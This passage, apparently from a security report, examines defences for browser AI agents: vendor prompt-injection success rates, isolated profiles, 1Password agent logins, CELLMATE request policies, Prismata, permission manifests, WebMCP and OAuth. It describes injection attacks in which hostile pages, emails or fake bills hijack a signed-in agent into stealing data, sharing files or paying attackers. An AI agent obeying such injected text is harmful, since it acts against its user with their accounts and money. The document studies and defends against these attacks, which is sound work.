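The vendors answer that injection succeeds far less often than it did. Anthropic's first figures date from August 2025, when it began testing the extension with 1,000 subscribers. In 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time when Claude acted without asking, and new safeguards reduced that to 11.2%. The programmer Simon Willison replied that 11.2% was "still a catastrophic failure rate", which was surely true for an agent that could open the user's mail.

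The attack success rates that Anthropic published with the general release are much lower. No attack in the company's original test succeeded against its newer models, so it replaced the test with a harder one that uses attacks from professional testers. Before any other safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and 3.8% succeeded against the newer Opus 5. Anthropic then added its two automatic checks, one that scans incoming pages for injected text and one that compares each action with the user's request. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the remaining successes by hand and judged them all low in severity. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives a success rate below 0.08% for a separate internal test with Opus 4.8.

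Perplexity built a detector for injected text in web pages, which it presents as one of several layers of defense. It published the detector's F1 score, which AiNews reports as about 0.91. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The score can't be converted into a rate of successful attacks.

Anthropic tested its own product, but the fall from 17.6% to 3.8% on the same set of attacks is real progress. The check on actions is also valuable because it can work even after the model has been fooled. Zenity's email attack dates from December 2025, before Opus 5, and may well fail against the current version.

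Even a small success rate adds up over many attacks. If each attack independently has a 0.3% chance of success, an agent that meets 100 attacks has a 26% chance of falling for at least one, and an agent that meets 231 has a 50% chance. An attacker who emails 100,000 people whose agents will read the message can expect about 300 successes, or about 80 at a rate of 0.08%. A test in which every attack fails doesn't prove that the rate is zero, since 1,000 failed attempts are statistically compatible with a true rate of 0.3%.

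Real attacks are not independent. Most attacks in a test set will fail however often they are repeated, so the average exaggerates the danger from a typical one. But an attacker can discard the failures and keep reusing whatever works until the vendor notices. People would actually meet the attacks that work, and the average is of very little use for judging how dangerous those are.

The figures also do not cover flaws like ClaudeBleed, in which a false request reached Claude as though the user had made it. A check that compares Claude's actions with the user's request could find that they match.

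The harm from a successful attack depends on what the agent can reach. If the 300 hijacked agents worked in signed-in browsers, the attacker could gain access to 300 mailboxes, but would gain nothing if each agent held only the electricity macaroon. A vendor that relied only on reducing the attack success rate would have to reduce it enormously to make up for that difference.

Anthropic tells Claude in Chrome users that the risk "is not zero" and recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. It also strongly advises against using the extension to manage money, handle legal documents or open work accounts that hold sensitive company data. This advice is sensible, but following it keeps the agent out of many of the accounts that made the signed-in browser attractive.

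## Atlas, isolated profiles and 1Password: agents that start signed out

A common precaution is to start the agent in a browser where the user isn't logged in to anything. Anthropic's advice to give Claude a separate browser profile is one form of this. OpenAI and Brave built it into their own browsers, and an agent on a remote computer usually starts signed out too. Most errands still require the user to log in somewhere, and then it matters where the new session cookie goes and how long the site will accept it.

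### Atlas's logged-out mode

ChatGPT Atlas was OpenAI's browser. Its agent normally worked in the user's current session and could use any site where the user was signed in. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes an optional logged-out mode, in which the agent used none of the cookies already in the browser and could not access the user's accounts without specific approval. OpenAI recommended this mode to reduce the risk that an attacker would get past the other safeguards and read the user's data or act as the user.

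Those other safeguards were fairly strict. The agent couldn't run code in the browser, so it had no script tool like the one that made Zenity's email attack on Claude so damaging. It also paused on sensitive sites, such as banks, until the user was watching.

In logged-out mode, the user's approval determined which sites the agent could log in to, but didn't limit what it could do there. A user who approved a bank login gave the agent a normal bank session. OpenAI's help article didn't specify where Atlas kept the resulting cookie or when the login ended.

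The feature no longer exists in this form. OpenAI shut Atlas down in August 2026 and moved its browsing agent to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists "account login support" among the improvements and doesn't mention a logged-out mode. Old Atlas logins may also still work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns that deleting ChatGPT conversations doesn't delete Atlas's cookies, and that users shouldn't assume uninstalling the browser does either. A website may accept an old cookie until the session expires or the user ends it from the site's settings.

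### Remote browsers

Some agents use a browser that runs on a provider's computer. When they reach a login page, they stop so the user can type the password into the remote browser. According to TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you*, these interruptions have undermined the purpose of handing a task to an agent.

After the login, the website sends its cookie to the remote browser, and the provider's software determines how long it stays there. Amazon's AgentCore Browser, a remote browser for developers who build agents, can keep logins for later use, as OpenAI's Operator can. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Customize AI agent browsing with proxies, profiles, and extensions in Amazon Bedrock* explains that a developer can save one session's cookies in a profile and load them in a later session. It recommends this where repeated logins would slow the agent down or where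 a shopping cart has to survive between sessions. An agent that uses a saved profile no longer starts signed out, and the live login is on a computer that the account holder can't inspect.

Typing the password by hand is also risky because the agent opened the login page, and injected text may have led it there. A careful user would check the address, but a fake bank page is easy to miss when the agent has just said it needs to use the bank's site.

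### Brave's isolated profile

Brave, whose researchers published the Reddit attack on Comet, began testing its own browsing agent in December 2025, according to Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025). When the user turns the feature on, Brave creates an isolated browser profile for the agent. Cookies, logins, caches and other site data don't cross between this profile and the user's own. Brave considers this complete separation the safest approach for now because it limits the harm if an attacker manipulates the model.

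Brave also uses a second model to compare each action the agent plans with the user's request. This model doesn't receive the text of web pages directly, so a hostile page can influence it only through the agent's output, which Brave concedes could still happen. The agent can't open the browser's settings or unencrypted pages. Brave decided against asking for permission on each new site because frequent, uninformative prompts train people to ignore them.

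According to Brave's help page, the agent's profile and its data persist after the user closes the window, and the user can return to the profile later, clear it or remove it. A new login therefore lasts as long as the website allows, unless the user ends it sooner. Someone who logs in to a shop in January, a mailbox in February and a bank in March could have an agent with access to all three by April, though the user's main profile would still be safe.

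Other browser agents commonly leave data behind, as Brave does. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, a 2025 study, lists how long cookies and caches are kept among the design choices that can harm users' privacy. It evaluated eight browser agents and found 30 privacy vulnerabilities, at least one in each.

Brave tells testers to avoid sensitive tasks. Most of its suggested uses, such as comparing prices or checking facts, need no login, and the isolated profile protects users very well during those tasks. By May 2026 the feature had moved from Brave's test version to all release versions, although users still have to enable it through an experimental setting.

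### How 1Password signs an agent in

An agent that starts signed out needs a way to log in that doesn't involve giving it the password. The password manager 1Password released one for Claude on 16 July 2026. 1Password for Claude is a beta for Mac users with a paid Claude plan, and it works through Claude in Chrome. 1Password's security documentation describes the process in detail:

1. The user connects the Claude desktop app to the 1Password app once. 1Password checks that the app really comes from Anthropic, and the user confirms the connection.
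2. Each time Claude starts a new session, 1Password issues keys for that session. Claude has to prove that it holds them whenever it makes a request, and a login released to one session isn't available to any other.
3. When Claude reaches a login page, it tells 1Password which site it wants to enter and can add a reason. 1Password treats this as an untrusted claim and uses it only to find matching logins and show the user a prompt.
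4. The user chooses a login or refuses, and confirms the choice with a fingerprint or other biometric check.
5. Claude stops reading the page. 1Password's browser extension checks that the page matches the website saved with the login, fills in the form and submits it.
6. If the login succeeds, Claude continues in the signed-in account. If it fails, 1Password clears the form before Claude looks at the page again.

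Claude sees the login's title, username and website, but never the password. 1Password can also fill in one-time codes that it generates itself. It doesn't yet support passkeys, which replace a password with a cryptographic key, and according to its setup guide, buttons such as "Sign with Google" may not work.

While an agent controls a browser tab, the extension also hides its buttons and suggestions there. This lock, called Agentic Mode, works even for people who have never connected Claude. It addresses the weakness behind Zenity's theft of 1Password credentials through Comet. In January, *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) had advised users to change their settings, since an agent in a browser with an unlocked extension could do much of what the user could. Its advice to turn off automatic sign-in to 1Password's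 website is probably still worth following, because Agentic Mode locks the extension and the website is a separate way into the vault.

In October 2026 the company announced 1Password for Agents, which extends the idea to Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and dots, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and other assistants. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over to your preferred AI agent* describes much the same sequence. The agent identifies itself with a special key, then 1Password tells the user which agent is requesting access and why, and fills in the login if the user approves. According to TechRadar, the approval takes place on a trusted device. Muse and Grok Bot were due to be among the first agents to get the feature, with OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's Claude Duet to follow.

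1Password also has an early-access version for remote browsers, built with Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents. The user approves the login on their own device. According to 1Password's developer guide, the login travels over an encrypted channel to a copy of the 1Password extension in the remote browser, and the extension fills it in. The user doesn't have to type a password into a page the agent has chosen, but the website's cookie still ends up in Browserbase's browser.

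### When access ends

The launch announcement, *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026), says that Claude's access "ends when the task is complete", as does Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*. Claude has to request permission again before it can use the same credential in another task, according to Help Net Security's *Claude can now sign into websites with 1Password without exposing your credentials*.

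That describes Claude's access to the login stored in 1Password. The extension keeps an encrypted copy of an approved login in memory and destroys it when the agent signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes or after nine hours at the latest. The website's session is separate. The website sent Chrome a session cookie when it accepted the password, and the steps 1Password describes don't include signing out of the website. If the cookie lasts two weeks, the lifetime Barth thought reasonable, Claude could return to the account the next day without a 1Password prompt, because there would be no login form to fill in.

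Engadget reports that 1Password for Agents grants access that lasts only one session. Within a session, the agent can stay signed in to several sites. The Geek's *1Password открыл ИИ-агентам доступ к аккаунтам без передачи паролей*, a Russian report on the launch, explains that this spares the agent from asking for a login at every step of a long task. Whether access fully ends with the session depends on the browser, because cookies can remain in the user's own browser but are deleted if a provider deletes the agent's browser after each session.

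### Hiding a password and limiting a login

1Password for Claude hides passwords from Claude and limits which logins it can use, so Claude gets one out of perhaps several hundred in the vault. It doesn't limit what Claude can do once signed in, so Cohen and Culea's claim that Claude "only gets the access it needs, when it needs it" isn't true inside an account.

In one of their own examples, a small business owner asks Claude for a revenue summary from the payment company Stripe and approves the login. The summary requires only permission to read some figures, but an owner's login normally also allows refunds and changes to the bank account that receives the money. A hijacked agent could use those powers without learning the password.

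1Password acknowledges this in its security documentation, which lists "The agent acts inside the signed-in session" among the accepted risks. Once Claude has signed in, control over what it does depends on Anthropic's safeguards. Aashish Tripathi, 1Password's chief product officer, told the press that an agent should be able to work "without getting permanent access to everything behind the account". 1Password for Agents can make the access less permanent, but during the session the agent can still reach everything behind the account that the website doesn't protect with a further check.

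Some banks ask for the password again before they add a payee, but this may not stop an agent that doesn't know the password. An approved login remains available to the same Claude session, so 1Password might fill it in a second time without asking the user. That would depend on how the bank builds the page and how 1Password handles repeated requests.

Hiding the password is still worthwhile. A thief who has it can log in from another computer, perhaps months later, and try it on other sites, while a thief who can only steer the agent can do damage only through the agent while it is signed in. 1Password also checks the website's address, so it won't fill in a bank password on an imitation of the bank's page. Neither protection would have stopped the version of Zenity's attack in which Claude shared every file in a user's Google Drive, because Claude was already signed in and needed no password.

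An agent can also make costly mistakes without an attacker. 1Password's page for the new product suggests letting an agent into airline and Airbnb accounts to book a trip. Engadget points out that the agent might book the wrong holiday with no option to cancel. Hiding the password doesn't prevent that either, but a spending limit would at least cap the loss.

1Password sells a product that limits authority, but it is for companies. Its Privileged Access software creates an account or permission when someone requests it, restricts it to the task and removes it when the session ends (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company can do this because it controls its own databases and cloud servers. A bank's customer can't create a new kind of permission at the bank, so 1Password can only give them control over whether the agent logs in. Giving the agent its own account would also limit it, if the bank allowed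 that.

### The electricity bill in both designs

Suppose the user gives the March bill to an agent in a new isolated profile with no password manager. The agent opens the webmail site and finds a login page. Even if it has already read hostile pages, it can do little harm to the user's accounts, because it isn't signed in to any of them.

Once the user logs in to the mailbox, the agent has full authority over the mail account, and the profile also protects other accounts less well. An attacker who controlled the agent could ask a shop to reset the user's password, open the reset link in the mailbox and log in to the shop, even though the profile never contained the shop's cookie. Two-factor login at the shop would prevent this unless the second factor was email.

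After the agent finds the bill, the user logs in to the bank, which gives the agent the rest of the access it lacked when it started signed out. Both cookies may remain in the profile after the task, so the agent could start the next errand already signed in to the mailbox and perhaps the bank.

With 1Password for Claude, whether the agent starts signed out depends on which Chrome profile the user chooses. In the user's ordinary profile, the mailbox is probably already signed in, so Claude can read it without going through 1Password. The integration matters only on sites where the user is signed out. For Claude to start without access to the mailbox or the bank, the user would have to set up a separate profile, as Anthropic advises, with both the Claude and 1Password extensions installed.

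In that profile the user would see two prompts, one for the mailbox and one for the bank. Both logins are necessary for the errand, so a sensible user would approve them. Claude's authority would return at the same two points as before, when the mail service and the bank accepted the logins. If the bank then sent a code by email, Claude could read it, because 1Password hides only the codes that it fills in itself. (Cohen and Culea say that Claude can complete purchases, but Anthropic's permissions guide prohibits this, so a compliant Claude would stop before paying. Another agent might not.)

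Neither design protects against a fake bill, because the attacker needs only the agent's bank session and has no use for the password.

Combining isolated profiles with 1Password would help more than using either alone. An isolated profile gathers logins mainly because logging in again is tedious. With 1Password the user only has to approve a prompt, so clearing the agent's cookies after every errand becomes practical.

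The user could also split the errand between two agents. The first would have access to the mailbox and report the payee and the amount. The user would check these against an earlier bill and pass them to a second agent, which would have access only to the bank. An instruction hidden in an email couldn't reach the second agent unless the user copied it across. The two agents would need separate profiles. 1Password keeps the logins for two Claude sessions apart, but sessions in the same Chrome profile share cookies, so the first agent could use the bank session that the second had opened.

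Many electricity companies let customers see and pay their bills online, which may be an even simpler way to handle this one. The user could save a payment card on the company's website, since 1Password for Claude doesn't fill in card details, and approve a login to that site alone. The agent wouldn't need access to the mailbox or the bank. If it went wrong, it could overpay the electricity company or change the user's details there, but it couldn't send money to a stranger unless the website allowed that.

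## CELLMATE and Chrome's origin limits: restricting what a live session can be used for

An agent signed in to an account can do whatever the account holder can, even with an isolated profile or 1Password. A middle course is to leave the session cookies in place and put a check between the agent and the website that allows only some uses of the session. Google has added a coarse check to Chrome, based on which sites a task involves. Meng and colleagues, who analysed the attack on Operator, built a finer one called CELLMATE, which can block an individual order that costs too much.

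### Agent Origin Sets

An origin is roughly one website, which the browser identifies by protocol, host name and port number. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google wants to restore part of the barrier between origins that agents bypass, in this case for Gemini in Chrome. The design keeps two sets of origins for each task. Gemini can read content from read-only origins but can't click or type on them, while on read-writable origins it can read, click and type. Content from any other origin, such as an advert inside a shop's page, never reaches the model.

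The model that plans the agent's actions can propose a new site, but a separate gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the task. This function doesn't receive text from web pages, so injected text can't influence it directly. Chrome runs a similar check when a page tries to move the browser to a new origin. Chrome also restricts the addresses the model writes to known, public ones, because an address can carry stolen data. For example, if an agent opens example.com/4417, whoever runs example.com learns the number.

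This should help against attacks like the one on Operator, where text in a GitHub report led the agent to the user's Hacker News account. Investigating a GitHub report doesn't require Hacker News, so the gating function should block access to that site.

It helps much less with the March electricity bill. The agent has to type and click to search the mailbox and open a message, so the webmail site would have to be read-writable, and so would the bank's site. Origin Sets would protect every other site where the user is signed in, but the agent would keep nearly all its power over the email and bank accounts, which matter most.

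The first version was also simpler than the design. Parker says it tracked only the read-writable set, so it limited where Gemini could act but not yet what it could read. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports a successful cross-origin data theft in OpenAI's Atlas. The researchers found that Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet also met the preconditions for the same attack, if a prompt injection succeeded.

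Chrome has other safeguards that help more in the bill example. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each planned action with the user's goal and sees only a description of the action, much like the checking model in Brave's agent. The user must also confirm before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, including banks, or signs in with a saved password. Before a payment or a message, Parker writes, the agent "will try to pause" and get permission. The wording is weaker because Chrome first has to recognise that a click will send money, which is harder than checking an address against a list.

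### Why rules about clicks fail

A rule about sites can't express "buy this, but only if it costs less than 50 dollars". Meng and colleagues explain that rules about what the agent may click don't work well either, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. A rule that allows a click at one position on the screen, such as (246, 1023), is therefore useless.

Blocking one kind of action doesn't work either. To keep an agent off Hacker News, the researchers forbade it to open that address directly, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. An agent can usually reach the same page by several routes, and nobody can list them all in advance.

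All of these routes end with the browser sending the site the same kind of request. An HTTP request has an address and a method, usually GET to fetch something or POST to submit something. On GitLab, a code-sharing site, adding a key that lets its holder into an account sends a POST request to an address ending in "user_settings/ssh_keys", whichever buttons the agent clicked. CELLMATE therefore checks requests, which it can do without information about which agent is running or why the agent clicked.

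### A coffee maker for under 50 dollars

The address of a request is often hard to interpret without knowing the site. Meng and colleagues propose that each website publish an agent sitemap, a file that matches its security-relevant requests to named actions. Their partial sitemap for Amazon has three:

| Request | Action | Policy that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| GET, cart page | ViewCart | Allow |
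| POST, cart page | UpdateCart | Allow |
| POST, address for placing an order | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is no more than a chosen limit |

The website, a company's administrators or a trusted third party writes the policies in the right-hand column. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular coffee maker on Amazon if the total is under 50 dollars. CELLMATE handles the request like this:

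1. A language model reads the request and lists the websites it names, which gives amazon.com. If the user had only asked for a coffee maker, without naming a shop, CELLMATE would grant nothing.
2. The model receives Amazon's policies and selects the smallest set that the task needs. It reads only the user's request and the policies, so text on a web page can't influence the choice.
3. It fills in any values that the policies require, in this case a maximum of 50.
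4. The user sees the chosen policies and the limit, corrects them if necessary and approves them. They stay fixed until the user changes them.
5. A browser extension checks every request that the agent's session sends. When the agent tries to place the order, the extension compares the total with 50 and blocks the order if it is higher.

The approved policies are very close to a task envelope. CELLMATE also refuses requests to unrelated websites by default, so a hijacked agent couldn't go from Amazon to the user's mailbox. Pages need some outside servers to load things like pictures, so each site's developers supply a list of exceptions. The CELLMATE paper's example list for Amazon has four entries, one of which covers every server under an advertising domain.

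The total is hard to check because Amazon shows it on the checkout page but doesn't include it in the request that places the order. The sitemap therefore has to specify where the total appears on the page, and the extension keeps a copy that it updates as the page changes. If the agent raised the quantity from one to three and ordered immediately, the extension might still have the old total. Amazon disables its checkout button while it recalculates, but other shops may not, so the researchers added a component that delays the agent until each change has taken effect.

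Even with a correct total, the policy doesn't cap the agent's overall spending, because it checks each order separately. An agent limited to orders under 50 dollars can place two 49-dollar orders and spend 98 dollars. The electricity macaroon had the same gap. CELLMATE has an optional counter that lets the user or an administrator allow one order under 50 dollars and no others.

The counter tracks requests, so an order that fails because the card was declined could use up the allowance, and the user would have to approve another. That seems a minor inconvenience. Even with the counter, a hijacked agent could spend the 49 dollars on something the user doesn't want.

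### Choosing the right policies

Policy selection is the step most likely to go wrong, because a language model does it. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 209 tasks: 149 in online shops, 36 on travel sites and 24 on code-sharing sites. In every category, each model chose exactly the right policies for 94% to 100% of the tasks. Overall, GPT-5.1 made eight mistakes, Gemini five and Claude two.

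The models were less accurate at filling in values such as a spending limit. In the 32 shopping tasks that needed one, GPT-5.1 got both the policies and the values right in 27, Gemini in 26 and Claude in 31. In a typical mistake, the request was to add a hair dryer to the cart and then change the quantity to three, and models often left out the quantity for the first step. The samples are small, but error rates of 16% for GPT-5.1 and 19% for Gemini would be high for the part of the policy that limits the agent's spending. The user's approval is supposed to catch such errors, but that depends on the user reading the dialog.

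Not all errors in choosing policies are dangerous. One model left out the permission to rename a list it was told to create and rename, which would only have stopped the agent halfway. Another mistook a wishlist for a shopping cart because the request mentioned a price. Errors weaken security when they grant too much, such as permissions for optional settings the user never mentioned. Meng and colleagues give examples of each kind but no counts.

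The tasks were also more specific than real requests. The researchers started from an existing benchmark and rewrote tasks that were too vague. For example, they added a brand, a size and a 50-dollar checkout limit to a request for a "striped off-shoulder top". This was reasonable, since CELLMATE rejects requests that don't name a website. But people often leave such details out, and the scores don't show how often CELLMATE would reject their requests or how the models would handle the vague ones it accepts. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes on the same tasks.

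### Twelve scripted attacks on GitLab

Meng and colleagues tested the blocking itself on two tasks from WASP, a benchmark for attacks on browsing agents. One task was to comment on a GitLab issue (a problem report), and the other was to upvote one. The models chose the right policies for both.

WASP's injected texts are fairly weak. In the researchers' tests without CELLMATE, they fooled OpenAI's o1 less than 17% of the time and the other models less than 7%. With success rates that low, it is hard to tell whether the defence stopped an attack or the model ignored it. So the researchers left the model out and wrote 12 scripts, one for each of WASP's attacks on GitLab. Each script carried out the attacker's goal directly in the browser, such as deleting a project, stealing an access credential or adding the attacker as a collaborator. CELLMATE blocked all 12.

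This is better evidence than a low attack success rate would have been. A script that obeys the attacker completely represents the worst possible hijacking, so the result doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists injected text. Anthropic's published figures for Claude in Chrome do depend on that, because they measure how often the agent falls for an attack.

But all 12 goals required a request that the policies didn't allow. The test therefore shows that the extension enforces its rules on GitLab, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could do harm within those rules. A fixed script also doesn't look for other ways to get around them. In the commenting task, the agent had permission to write comments, and CELLMATE doesn't check their content. An attacker could have the agent copy private text into a comment that outsiders can read. Tran-Truong and colleagues proved that a checker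 can't stop this kind of leak if it ignores content.

One site is also weak evidence about others. GitLab is open-source, and its framework ties each address to a named function, so the researchers could work out what the requests meant from the code. They still wrote their sitemap of 51 actions by hand. A bank's website may be much less orderly, and only the bank can read its code.

The CELLMATE paper also reports timings for a sequence of 11 page loads on GitLab, repeated 30 times. The sequence took 13.93 seconds without CELLMATE, 7.25% longer with 100 entries in the sitemap, and 15% longer with 300. That adds at most about 0.2 seconds per page, which users would hardly notice next to the time a model takes to decide on each action.

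### Who will write the sitemaps

CELLMATE depends on websites publishing sitemaps and keeping them up to date. Meng and colleagues argue that sites have reason to do this, because their developers understand the site's requests best and want to protect users. They compare the effort to writing documentation for a programming interface. Sites already publish files for search engines and security settings for browsers, but an agent sitemap has to cover every sensitive action and change whenever the site does. A large shop might do this work, but a small electricity company probably won't. For popular sites, a maintained public list like EasyList, which many ad blockers use, seems a more likely source.

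An incomplete sitemap is a security problem as well as an inconvenience. CELLMATE refuses requests by default, which keeps the agent off unrelated sites, but Meng and colleagues say it falls back to the status quo where a sitemap is incomplete or wrong. A dangerous request that the developers forgot to list might therefore go through.

The prototype also doesn't check WebSockets, the lasting connections that many sites use for live updates, because their messages often come in private formats. It handles one user request at a time, without follow-up instructions, and assumes that no malicious extension is running in the same browser. The researchers remark that a user with a malicious extension has bigger problems than prompt injection, which is fair, although ClaudeBleed showed how an extension with no special permissions could exploit an agent.

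For the electricity bill, the user would have to name the webmail service and the bank in the request. If both provided good sitemaps, the agent could read mail and make one payment under 80 dollars, but it couldn't send mail, add a payee or visit a shop to reset the user's password there. The agent would still need to read the mailbox, perhaps all of it, unless the mail service offered a policy for messages from one sender. A fake bill would still work unless the bank's policy restricted the payee as well as the amount, because CELLMATE doesn't track where a payee's name came from.

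### Prismata: limits without the website's help

In *Prismata*, Villa and Tan (2026) object that CELLMATE needs developers to map each site by hand. Their system works on ordinary pages and decides, for each task, which parts of a page the agent can see and which it can use.

Software has to read a page to find out what its buttons do, and the page may contain an attacker's text. Prismata avoids much of this risk by using the structure of the page. A web page is a tree, in which a button sits inside a panel, the panel inside a section and so on up to the root. For each button, link or form field, a language model is given only the user's task and the path from the root to that element, and decides whether the task needs it. A malicious product review written to make the agent press "Reset password" normally sits on a different branch from that button, so the model doesn't see the review when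 it makes its decision about the button.

Sometimes an attacker's text is on the path, for example in a profile section that contains a button for sending a private message. Prismata therefore also works down the tree from the top and labels each layer before the model sees the next. If a layer has a heading such as "Customer reviews", everything beneath it counts as written by users and can't regain a higher level of trust. Prismata hides this content from the agent if the task doesn't need it, and otherwise makes it readable but not clickable. Ordinary code, not a model, then rejects any click that the labels don't permit.

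To see how often this would fail, the researchers examined 5,664 saved pages, on which language models had marked 90,408 pieces of content from outsiders. Only 1,086 of these, or 1.2%, had something clickable beneath them. In 94 of those cases, no heading or similar clue came first to warn the model. Of the 94, 79 were plain links, which on a well-built site only open a page without changing anything, leaving 15 other cases. The count relies on the language models' labels, but it suggests that web pages usually keep outsiders' text apart from the controls.

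Villa and Tan tested Prismata with GPT-5.4 mini on WebArena, a set of working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. They attacked the agent with three kinds of pop-up designed to get it to click. On average, the attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time without Prismata and 0.7% with it. When there was no attack, the agent completed 29.9% of its tasks without Prismata and 26.6% with it, a drop of about one ninth.

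The pop-ups were easy for Prismata to stop, because a pop-up advert is almost never part of the task and can be removed. An injection that tries to use the site's own controls is harder to stop. A WASP test in which the attacker wants to change the account's email address comes close to this, but only one of 21 such attacks worked even without Prismata, so stopping it shows very little. In tests on 20 tasks, stronger pop-ups adapted to get past the defence succeeded in 65% to 100% of cases without Prismata and never with it.

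Prismata costs more to run than CELLMATE because it uses models to label pages as the agent works. In a matched run of 20 tasks, the agent's own model calls took about 1,650 seconds without Prismata and about 1,780 with it. The labelling models added roughly 2,350 seconds, even though Prismata reuses labels on similar pages. The run's cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62. Prismata also covers only agents that read pages as text, and many agents work partly from screenshots.

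Prismata resembles the click rules that Meng and colleagues reject. It avoids the problem of screen positions by judging each control afresh from its place on the page, but it has to rely on a model's judgement, whereas CELLMATE looks up each request in a file. It also can't enforce the 50-dollar limit, because it can only let the agent use the "Place order" button or disable it.

### Permission manifests and WebMCP

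Two other proposals rely on the website to take part, but neither is mainly a defence against a hijacked agent. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sites publish a file called agent-permissions.json, modelled on robots.txt, which tells search engines which pages not to visit. A site can use the file to forbid agents to click certain buttons, limit them to ten posts an hour or require a person's confirmation. The file can also contain guidelines in plain English, such as a rule against sending direct messages to other users, and links to an interface the site prefers agents to use.

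Marro and colleagues wrote a small library that blocks forbidden clicks before they reach the page. It works only if the agent's developer installs it, and the proposal deliberately leaves out enforcement. They think well-known agents will comply, as the big search engines do with robots.txt, because sites will then have less reason to block them. That may be right, but a manifest protects the user only incidentally. It records what the site allows any agent to do, not that this user wanted one coffee maker. A rule requiring a person to confirm every purchase would still be useful. The plain-English guidelines add a small risk because a hostile site could hide an injection in them, so the paper advises developers to treat them as untrusted text.

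*WebMCP*, a draft from the Web Machine Learning Community Group with editors from Google and Microsoft, describes how a page can offer named tools to an agent, such as one for searching or checking out. Each tool has a description and a list of the inputs it takes. The agent calls the tool instead of working out which button to press. The draft isn't an official web standard, but Google (2026) describes a public trial of WebMCP that starts with version 149 of Chrome.

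WebMCP tools run as scripts inside the page, so they use the existing session. The sample tool in KDnuggets' *Here's Why WebMCP is Exciting* looks up a customer's orders, and a comment in its code says that the user's session cookies are already present. An agent that calls such a tool has the user's full authority for whatever the tool does, and the signed-in page still has all its ordinary buttons. WebMCP makes the agent more efficient but leaves the confused deputy problem in place.

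WebMCP would nevertheless make checking much easier. A call to a payment tool with a payee and an amount is as readable as an entry in an agent sitemap, and the site writes the tool for its own benefit, to make agents work better. Developers can mark a tool as read-only, as consequential or as likely to return text from outsiders, according to Google's security guidance (2026). These marks are hints, and the agent or the browser decides what to do with them.

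The group's security work is behind the rest. Minutes from W3C (2025), the web standards organisation that hosts the group, show that a first document on security and privacy had just arrived in December 2025 and that permissions for specific actions were up for discussion. By May 2026 the group still had no draft of a formal threat model, though it agreed to seek reviews from security and privacy specialists (W3C, 2026). According to InfoQ (2026), an agent can also expose gaps in a site's permissions that human judgement used to cover. A support worker may know not to refund more than 100 dollars without asking, even though the website would allow it. An agent with the worker's session and a refund tool won't apply that limit unless somebody tells it to.

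### Whose authority the agent uses

Under all of these arrangements, an agent in a signed-in browser acts with the user's session and has no authority of its own. The arrangements differ in who sets the limits and what enforces them.

| | Who sets the limits | What enforces them | Can it keep one order under 50 dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | A gating function, for each task | Chrome | No, though Chrome tries to get the user's confirmation before a purchase |
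| CELLMATE | The site or a third party writes policies, a model selects them and the user approves | An extension that checks requests | Yes, with the counter on |
| Prismata | Models, from the task and the page's structure | Software between the agent and the browser | No, it can only allow or disable the order button |
| Permission manifest | The website | The agent's own software, if its developer cooperates | No, but it can require a person's confirmation |
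| WebMCP | The website, in the code of each tool | That code and the website's server | Only if the site builds in a limit and the agent has no other way to order |

Origin Sets are the easiest to deploy, because Google can ship them to every Chrome user without any website's cooperation. CELLMATE gives by far the most precise control where a good sitemap exists, and Prismata might cover the many sites that will never publish one. Using all three together would make sense, since a site-level limit would still hold if a model mislabelled a button.

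All three checks run on the agent's side of the connection, and the website receives no information about them. A bank customer might set an $80 limit in CELLMATE and still have an $8,000 payment get past the extension, perhaps because the sitemap had missed an older payment page. The bank would receive a valid session cookie and, unless it had a check of its own, make the payment.

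## OAuth access tokens issued to an agent

For the bank to enforce a limit itself, the limit has to arrive with the request, and an access token can carry it. OAuth, the usual procedure for issuing such tokens, was designed for a website that needs something from a user's account on another website.

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs photos from a user's photo-sharing account. Without OAuth, the user would have to give the service their password, which it would store and could use to do anything in the account. To revoke its access, the user would have to change the password, which would also lock out every other service that used it. With OAuth, the printing service gets its own credential, which the user can cancel without affecting other services.

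### The authorization-code flow

Four parties take part when an agent gets a token for the electricity bill. The user owns the bank account. The client is the program that asks for access, in this case the software that runs the agent. The authorization server is the part of the bank that checks who the user is and issues tokens. The service (Hardt calls it the resource server) is the part of the bank that accepts tokens and makes payments. The exchange goes like this:

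1. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server, along with the client's identifier, the scope it wants, the address to send the browser back to and a value called the state, which the client uses to recognise the reply.
2. The user signs in to the bank and sees a consent screen, the page on which an account holder approves a program's request for access. The client never sees the password.
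3. If the user approves, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with the state and an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends that it last ten minutes at most.
4. The client sends the code directly to the authorization server, without going through the browser. If the bank gave the client a secret when it registered, the client also proves its identity.
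5. The authorization server checks the code, the client and the return address, and replies with an access token. It may add a refresh token, which the client can later trade for new access tokens.
6. The client sends the access token with its payment request, and the service checks the token before it pays.

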